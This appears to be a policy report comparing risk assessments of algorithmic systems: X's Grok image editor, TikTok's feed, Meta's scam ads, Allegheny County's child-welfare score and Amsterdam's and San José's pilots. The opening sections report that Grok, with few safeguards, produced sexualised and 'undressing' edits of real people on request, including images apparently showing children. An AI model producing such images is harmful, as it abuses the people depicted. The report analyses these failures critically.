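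Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok's three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases. She wants the Commission to define "related system", because otherwise a platform can leave out whatever it likes. Her reading fits Article 34, which expressly includes algorithmic systems, and how Grok worked, since its account took requests and posted images on X itself. The standalone Grok app is a harder case. The Commission can bring a chatbot under the act directly, as it did with ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI will therefore be legally required to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being.

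### Could X have foreseen it?

Apps that use AI to undress women in photographs first appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. People were promoting such tools on X too. Marsh begins *Sexualized images on X* with a post inviting readers to see their neighbours unclothed. He writes that the problem went well beyond Grok and that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it. X had named the harm in its own report in August 2025, the same month xAI advertised a mode for sexual content.

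Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times that earlier tools had never been so widely distributed, so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform. His remark suggests that nobody had seen abuse on this scale before, but also that the scale could have been foreseen, because X knew how many people it could reach. It reported more than 94 million monthly users in the EU. An assessor who considered a known type of abuse alongside an audience of that size would have had good reason to expect a great deal of it.

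Reinterpretation explains only a small part of the case, because X offered an image editor with few limits and people used it to edit images. Some users may, however, have come to see undressing people in photos differently. Someone who downloads an undressing app usually does so in private, but requests to Grok were public, and TechSpot reproduces a post that treats them as the joke of the new year. People who would never have looked for such an app may have joined in because others were doing it. X could hardly have predicted that, or how fast the habit spread, but it did not need to, because blocking the edits would have worked whatever people's reasons for requesting them.

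X could also have discovered the problem with a short trial. If the first users had behaved like the later ones, and only the newspaper's 41% of images had been sexualised, a reviewer who looked at 100 images would have seen about forty. At the Center's rate, the reviewer would have needed about 600 images for a 95% chance of finding one that probably showed a child. Invited testers might have behaved better than the public did, but the rates would have had to be much lower for X to miss the problem. X would not have needed skilled testers to imitate adversaries, because Grok had so few safeguards to get around.

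### The ban on nudification tools

Lawmakers responded by banning the tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI contained no ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included its own version. The two agreed on a text in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

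According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban prohibits companies from selling AI systems in the EU that are meant to create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies also may not sell systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. Deployers are liable only if they use a system for that purpose, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

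The requirement for safety measures matters most for a general tool such as Grok, whose maker can say that it never intended these images. It obliges the maker to consider predictable misuse before the product goes on sale. However, Cuatrecasas notes that altering existing material does not count as manipulation under the ban if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Some of the humiliating edits that people requested in January may therefore fall outside the ban.

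Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when the EU has not vigorously enforced the existing ones. She is right that the DSA already required X to assess these risks. But that duty applies only to very large platforms, and most undressing apps are small. The ban covers those apps too.

### TikTok and Meta, which did name the risk

Including a risk in the assessment may not be enough. In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed, which recommends more videos like those a user has already watched or liked. Endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm vulnerable adults and minors, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The finding concerns both TikTok's risk assessment and its measures against the risk. TikTok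 disputes it, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 report, which described the danger quite precisely. Using the term "Concentrated Content", TikTok accepted that repeated viewing could affect well-being even when every video obeyed its rules. But it gave one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the severity medium-high, the probability likely and the residual risk medium. These ratings don't show how much of the risk came from rabbit holes.

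Isola also found that TikTok's evidence did not match its main safeguard, which is a set of models that avoid showing similar videos in a row when repeating the theme could be harmful. To support its medium rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard deals with videos that break no rule, so counting removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok also did not say how much repetition it tolerates. It could, for example, have measured how often its feed shows a teenager five videos in a row on the same theme and reported whether that number was falling.

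Meta's case involved an old problem. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of such advertisements, with billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, which the Commission says stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual reports. In its first report, Meta had even added its own category, "deceptive and misleading", to the risks the law lists (Bernard, 2024, *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*).

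The Commission says Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-made images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. It also says Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and answer in writing. Its defence may depend on what "largely unchanged" means, because a steady risk could reflect either inaction or growing efforts by Meta against scammers who were also improving.

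Civil society groups have found similar weaknesses in other reports. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive development in how platforms treated elections and public debate in the second round. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analyzes the first three rounds and doubts that the reports, in their current form, can hold platforms accountable. These groups campaign for stricter rules, so their criticism is unsurprising, but the Commission's two preliminary findings are consistent with it.

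### The five checks

| Check | X: Grok's image editing | TikTok: rabbit holes | Meta: scam advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No: the reports never mention Grok | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Partly: AI-made abuse images, but not from X's own tool | Yes | Yes |
| Path | No | Partly: repetition, with little on how it builds up | Weak, according to the Commission |
| Size | No: ratings only | No: one rating for a broad category | Not properly assessed, according to the Commission |
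| Decision | None visible before launch | Some: a safeguard of unknown effect | Little: the risk stayed largely unchanged |

The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary, and the companies' answers could change the last two columns. X's column is based on published reports, so an unpublished assessment of Grok could still improve it.

X does worst on scope, which made its other failures more likely. Its staff could hardly predict how, or how often, people would misuse a tool they were not assessing. But the TikTok and Meta cases show that better scope would not have guaranteed a better outcome. X might have added a paragraph about Grok to its 2025 report, rated the risk medium, listed its existing safeguards and launched the feature anyway.

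A platform has little reason to do more than that. It decides what to assess, grades its own safeguards and chooses what to redact, while the Commission may take years to respond. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on scam advertisements. Grok's editing feature did most of its damage in under two weeks, so an investigation that starts afterwards can punish a missing assessment but comes too late to prevent most of the harm. The act could help more if the Commission asked for the pre-launch assessment at launch. In this case, it would have been enough to ask then whether Grok would undress people in photographs.

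## The Allegheny child-protection score: how caseworkers read a number

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Unlike X, which left its own chatbot out of its published risk reports, the county commissioned an ethical analysis of the planned tool, paid outside researchers to evaluate the results and let others watch its staff at work. The tool's users are employees, who did not choose the system and have to fit it into their jobs.

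### From county records to a score

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires it to investigate some reports to its child-protection hotline, mainly those alleging abuse. For the rest, which mostly concern neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to visit the family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, and that without the tool they chose to investigate nearly 50% of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed about a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the tool, so the comparison assumes that the tool is right.

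Screeners could already look up a family in the county's databases, but they had little time to read everything. The tool condenses the same records into one number:

1. It collects records on everyone named in the report. The first version used demographic data and each person's history with child welfare, the courts, public behavioural health services and public assistance, as Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain. The second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped public assistance and added birth records.
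2. For each child, a statistical model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates.
3. The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score stands for one twentieth of the range of cases, ranked by risk.
4. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the household.

The first version contained a second model, which estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The screen showed the higher of the two scores, so a 20 could mean that a court would probably remove the child or only that someone would probably report the child again. The county later dropped the second model because a high score from it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

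Showing the highest of several scores also put more families in the top range. Scores of 15 to 20 are six of the twenty possible scores, so they would cover 30% of cases if each child had a single score. In the county's data for 2016 to 2018, 58% of the children whose reports were left to staff discretion were in that range.

The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. In the first version, the tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's removal score was 18 or more, but a supervisor could screen the report out. By 2024 the county called this the "high-risk protocol", which applies if a child in the household is under 16. The screener sees the label instead of the number, and the software selects an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Under a "low-risk protocol", for scores of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven, the software screens the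 report out unless a supervisor overrides it. Investigators never see the score.

### What the ethicists expected

The county asked two outside academics, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the design. Their review, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), came out eight months after the launch, but it comments on design papers from early 2016 and refers to the tool in the future tense.

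They expected that families could suffer stigma, because people hold false beliefs about what it means to be "at risk". They thought the stigma might increase the risk itself and would often fall on people who were already looked down on. They also warned that the tool would learn from biased records. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to come into contact with the child welfare system, and the data could not show how much of this difference reflected need.

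Dare and Gambrill's main concern about staff was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. A screener who sees a high score may find reasons to agree with it. They wanted the county to train staff against this, limit who could see the score, monitor the tool continuously, and not use it as an excuse to cut staff.

They found the tool "ethically appropriate", subject to these recommendations. They argued mainly that the county should compare the tool with existing practice rather than with perfection, because staff were already making these decisions with their own errors and prejudices. They found it hard to imagine an ethical objection to using the most accurate tool available. This argument is persuasive if everyone agrees on what the tool should predict, but screeners turned out to disagree about that.

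They also thought that biased records mattered less here than in predictive policing, because a high score leads to further inquiry and help instead of punishment. This reasoning depends on whether families experience an investigator's visit as help.

The county's human services department said in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) that it had given staff three hours of training, restricted access to the score, and hired two organisations to evaluate the tool. Its policy was that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment.

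### Whether staff followed the score

The county hoped the tool would make decisions more accurate and more consistent. It hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to test this, and they compared about 31,000 children reported in the roughly 18 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months from December 2016. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons.

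The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports moderate gains in accuracy. A larger share of the children whom staff screened in turned out to need further services, although this gain faded somewhat. Decisions to screen out became slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. The county stopped requiring home visits for that age group at the same time, which probably explains the change. The evaluation found no sign that screeners had become more consistent, but the test covered only 11 of them and could have detected only a very large effect.

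The tool had influenced staff without controlling them:

| Risk level shown by the tool | Share of children screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

Staff overrode about four in ten of the "mandatory" recommendations. The county gave this disagreement as one possible reason decisions had not become more consistent.

A software fault provided a rare test of whether staff disagreed with the tool for good reasons. For part of the time the first version was in use, it misread some records, often as zeros, and showed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen for 11,802 reports, then compared the displayed and corrected scores with staff decisions.

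Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

This is good evidence that caseworkers did not follow the score blindly, but most of the families whom the tool flagged in error were still investigated. About 45% of all reports led to an investigation, so the label may have had some effect even when it was wrong. Many of the errors were also small, and a family with a true score of 17 is not obviously low-risk.

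De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff coped so well because they could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers wondered whether people hired later would cope as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of the same type of hotline decision, found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Over-trust may therefore increase as experienced people leave, even if neither the score nor the policy changes, and an evaluation in the first two years would miss the increase.

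### Two comparisons of racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule that would screen in every report with a score of 15 or more. By their figures, the rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in decisions by staff who used the tool was 9 percentage points.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated every calculation:

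| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held after the correction. The hypothetical rule exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it would send investigators to more families than staff did. But the "mandatory" label alone, which covered far fewer children, applied to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The score produced a larger gap than the staff's decisions at either threshold.

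The score predicted outcomes 4.5 points better than staff did in the first analysis but 2 points worse in the second, and the researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Staff decisions also affect the outcome that the score predicts, since an investigation can lead to a child's removal.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the tool was never meant to work without people. Two of the three helped to build it, so they have an interest in the result, though their method is open to inspection. They examined almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the racial gap in screening fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9, when the county introduced the tool. The gap dropped sharply at first and then rebounded, but the reduction lasted among reports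 with the highest scores.

Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a much smaller fall, from 7.8 points to 7.1, partly because their "before" period started only in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate of the reduction in the gap among the highest-risk reports also shrank between drafts, from 83% in a 2023 version of their paper, which the county cited in its 2024 summary, to 65% in the published version.

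A score more unequal than the staff could still make their decisions more equal. Before the tool, staff were more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same score. The default for the highest scores applied to both, so it increased investigations of high-scoring white families who would previously not have been investigated. Most of the effect that Rittenhouse and colleagues found is in the range where the default applies. They also found that cases in which staff screened out a report and a court removed the child within six months fell by 22% for reports involving white children and 11% for those involving Black children.

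The critics and the county are therefore both partly right. The score on its own would have widened the racial gap, and the county's use of it probably narrowed the gap a little.

### What screeners thought the number meant

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline office, observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The tool had been in use for about five years and still caused tension for many of them.

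Staff had little idea how the tool worked. The county accepts this finding in its 2024 summary, which says some staff reran the tool with slightly different information to see what would change the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which also recounts the study, describes this as a collaborative "game". It was a sensible response, since nobody had told them which facts affected the score. According to the county, the theories they formed were not always accurate. A screener with a wrong theory may discount the score in just the cases where it is useful.

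Staff also used the score to decide whether the present allegation called for a visit, but the model estimated what a court might do over two years. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites Kawakami and colleagues' finding that screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on the tool's predicted risk. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker interviewed by Cheng's team who thought that a prison term ten years earlier had no bearing on the current situation, though a model that counts criminal records can still take it into account.

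This difference helps explain both the overrides and the smaller racial gap. It also limits what we can learn about staff from any accuracy figure. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's target to scoring players at a game they are not playing.

Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Official policy was that the score never overrides clinical judgment, but the software required a supervisor's approval to depart from a high score. Staff learn what a score means from what happens when they ignore it, as well as from their three hours of training.

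The county has described the score in several ways. Allegheny County (2019) wrote that the tool predicts foster care placement. Another version of the department's page on the tool refers to future involvement in child welfare, and the current one to the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is a decision by officials and a judge, which is not the same as harm. A child can be harmed without anyone noticing, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Someone who takes the score as a measure of danger will trust it more than its training data justify.

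Canada's immigration department hides the rules of its study permit model from officers so that they won't rely on its approvals. But Allegheny's experience suggests that officers who don't know the rules may make up their own explanations of how the model works.

### A similar score in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such a tool helps children comes from a randomised trial in another county, which Allegheny's 2024 summary identifies as Larimer County, Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether the teams that decide on investigations could consult a score from 1 to 20 for each of 4,681 cases. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the design of Allegheny's tool, developed this one with colleagues. Like Allegheny's, it predicts removal from home within two years.

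The county used the score differently. About five people discussed each report together, and no score triggered an investigation by default. Consulting the score was voluntary, but teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated the same share of families as before. Hospital records come from outside the child welfare system, so this measure does not depend on what caseworkers think of a family, unlike most measures in the Allegheny studies. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these results were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. The trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, although Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance.

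With the tool, teams investigated more of the children at greater risk of harm but, surprisingly, not more of those with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score changed what they talked about. With the family's history already summarised, they seem to have paid more attention to what had changed in the home. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably have produced worse and less equal results than leaving the decision to the teams.

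In Allegheny, by contrast, the score mainly moved the highest-scoring cases towards investigation. After the launch, staff screened in 71% of the cases that qualified for the "mandatory" label, up from 58% of comparable cases before it. The two counties had similar scores from the same developers, but staff in one treated the number as a default and staff in the other used it as background for a discussion. An assessor who had only the model and its error rates could not have predicted this difference, because the effect also depended on each county's rules and habits for reading the score.

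The lasting reduction in Allegheny's racial gap occurred where the default applies, so it does not follow that the county should drop the default. No trial there has measured children's health. A second Colorado trial, run by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in a different agency, found that the tool shortened discussions by about 5%, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to show effects on children.

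Staff can also leave a tool almost unused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a program to suggest the best employment scheme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction into an office is a change of policy, so its designers should judge it by the resulting decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy.

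### Critics, replies and the tool today

Groups outside the hotline office also opposed the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described it as policy hidden in an algorithm that threatened families, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights, said its data analysis had confirmed bias in the tool. The Associated Press reported that the tool might flag parents with disabilities and that the US Justice Department was scrutinising it, though scrutiny does not establish that the county broke the law. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a web page that collects coverage of the department, lists all three accounts.

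Some of these concerns follow from the design. The first version counted a person's use of public behavioural health services, so a parent who got treatment through the county left a record that a parent with a private therapist might not. Showing the highest score in the household is also a policy choice that favours caution about children over leaving families alone, and a screener sees only the resulting score.

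In 2022, Stapleton and other researchers ran seven discussion groups with 35 participants, including parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profits. Participants objected to using predictive tools at all, saying they widened surveillance and strengthened the agency's punitive role. Some wanted the county to give the money to families instead.

The department replied that these concerns did not appear justified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the claim that the tool increases bias, but not to the objection about surveillance, which no figures on racial gaps could refute. Dare and Gambrill had played down the danger of biased records, arguing that a high score leads to help, but many participants did not see an investigation as help.

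The county still uses the tool and describes it as a way to support professional judgment. In 2024 it planned to train new staff in how the model works, give screeners feedback on their overrides, and perhaps replace the single score with several that predict different outcomes. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were using similar tools by then. In a 2021 ACLU survey, 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Some places tried such tools and dropped them.

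### The five checks

| Check | The ethical analysis and the county's response |
|---|---|
| Scope | Mostly: the score and its use at the hotline, with little on the default attached to high scores |
| Harm | Mostly: stigma, racial bias and over-trust, but not distrust by staff |
| Path | Partly: confirmation bias, but not guesswork about the score or a mismatch between its target and the screeners' question |
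| Size | No |
| Decision | Yes: training, limited access to the score and outside evaluation |

This is a better record than X's or OpenAI's. Dare and Gambrill identified over-trust as a danger, and the county took steps against it before anyone had measured it. Keeping the score from investigators also let researchers use the investigators' decisions as a partly independent test of the screeners'. Over-trust was limited in the first two years, though this may have been due more to experience than to training. Dare and Gambrill wrote much less about staff who would doubt the number or work around it.

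Nobody could easily have predicted from the design papers that screeners would rerun the tool to find out how it worked, or that their disagreements with it would narrow the racial gap. But the county could have asked a few screeners to use a prototype on old cases and explain what they thought the score meant. Most of them would probably have said they didn't know how the tool had calculated it.

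The county could easily have satisfied the size check by writing down, before the launch, what share of "mandatory" recommendations it expected staff to follow. It called them mandatory but also told staff that the score must never override their judgment, so the answer could have been anything from half to nearly all. When the figure came out at 61%, the department's summary treated it as a limit on what the tool could achieve, but also gave workers' willingness to use their discretion as a reason for the lack of adverse effects. Writing down a number in advance would have forced the county to decide whether it wanted staff to follow the recommendations or use their discretion.

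## City pilots in Amsterdam and San José: assessments combined with trials

Allegheny County learned how staff would treat its score only after the score was part of their work. Amsterdam and San José each tried a system on a limited scale and consulted people it might affect before deciding whether to adopt it. Amsterdam then abandoned its system, and San José dropped the most contested part of its own.

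### Amsterdam's plan for welfare applications

A caseworker reads each application for welfare benefits in Amsterdam and can refer it to the city's investigators. They may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The article reprints a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the reporters several versions of its model.

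In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much in benefits must pay it back (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025).

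Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. A score above 0.56 marked the application for investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

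The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled which of these cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that the cases were also unrepresentative. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases can easily flag too many ordinary applications.

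Amsterdam predicted in writing that Smart Check would flag fewer applicants than caseworkers did, and that a larger share of those flagged would turn out to have made errors. In one document, the city projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. A trial could directly contradict these predictions, which was not true of anything in the published assessments by OpenAI, X or Allegheny County.

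### Approvals, an objection and a correction for bias

The city carried out data protection and human rights assessments. It also consulted its own data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, asked city staff to stop in March 2022, after they had presented the plan to it in late 2021.

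An account from July 2024 on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists the committee's objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, and thought it disproportionate to process so much data to catch a few irregularities. In their letter, they estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, which roughly matches the city's own figures. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and investigators find nothing in more than half of those cases, they find a problem with fewer than 3.5% of applicants.

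The development team removed age and other variables that could introduce bias. In May 2022 it ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see how often the model had been right.

To decide whether the model was fair, the city had to choose a measure, and the answer depended on the choice. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

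| Measure | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch nationals by the last, because it was more often wrong when it flagged them. When the true rate of problems differs between two groups, making one of these measures more equal tends to make another less equal. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally.

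On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Agencies rarely test their existing process this way before introducing a model, and the result later became awkward for Amsterdam.

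The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted when the model learned. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened.

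Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project itself was a mistake. He warned that a model corrected for nationality bias overall could still discriminate against migrant women, for example, or those in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. A member of the enforcement staff checked each flag before a full investigation began, and another official made the final decision on benefits, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register. In the entry, the city told residents to expect better selection than staff could manage, fewer needless investigations and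 more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The journalists reported that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out those that needed investigation. The bias had reversed, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Applicants with children also fared worse, a bias the city had not checked for.

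The model probably flagged too many applicants because the city had calibrated its threshold on cases in which about half of the applicants deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold would easily have solved the problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain. A flag counted as wrong when staff did not uphold it, so their judgement, as well as the model, may have contributed to the pattern.

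The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The sources also disagree about how the model was compared with the caseworkers. The joint investigation states that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it had, the caseworkers' results would have had to come from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

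The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because the pilot was small. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. To have a good chance of detecting such a difference by the usual statistical standards, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications. The journalists reported what happened to these applicants, and the city was right that it could not tell whether the disparity would persist among later applicants.

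### Why Amsterdam stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot later that month. He afterwards told the council that he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

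Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues wanted to continue it for about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in 3,800 to 6,400 more applications, perhaps enough to settle whether the gap between men and women was real. But the city's condition was that it could prevent unintended discrimination with certainty. A larger sample would not have met that condition, because a trial can narrow the range of bias that may remain but can't reduce it to zero.

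Officials knew they had not worked out how much certainty to ask for. In October 2023 the city's executive replied to a critical report on algorithms in general from the local audit office. In the reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), it promised to discuss with the council how far the city could exclude bias and what trade-offs this would involve. It planned the discussion for the first half of 2024, but Groot Wassink had to decide about Smart Check before then.

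The caseworkers would not have met the condition either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the city had returned to a process with its own biases. The city has several times postponed a promised report on those biases. If bias had been the only problem, it would have been hard to justify abandoning the model without also correcting the caseworkers' biases. The stronger reason to stop was that, by the journalists' figures, the model did not improve accuracy, so there was no gain to offset the risk.

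If the city had trusted its tests and introduced the model for everyone without a pilot, more people would have faced needless investigations before anyone noticed the problem. However, in March 2022, before most of this testing, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and later recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

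### Cameras in San José

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, asked staff to find out whether computer vision could help enforce the city's 72-hour limit on street parking. From December, a municipal vehicle with cameras drove periodically through one district, and four companies tested their software on the footage. They used it to look for potholes, illegally dumped rubbish, blocked bicycle lanes, and tents and vehicles in which people were living. The city planned to run the pilot for six to ten weeks, but it lasted until July 2024.

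The city's privacy office expected problems and had already begun an impact assessment with the research institute Data & Society. The assessment relies on conversations. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which grew out of this and other pilots, recommends holding two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation and providing interpreters, gift cards and childcare. It states that the process does not quantify the changes a system causes.

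In the session template from the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, the Data & Society team that ran the assessment, the facilitator asks participants what they hope the technology could be used for, and then, "What are you worried it could be used for?" Participants describe what they think the city will do with it. Canada's questionnaire has no such question, and the officials who fill it in describe how they will limit a system's use.

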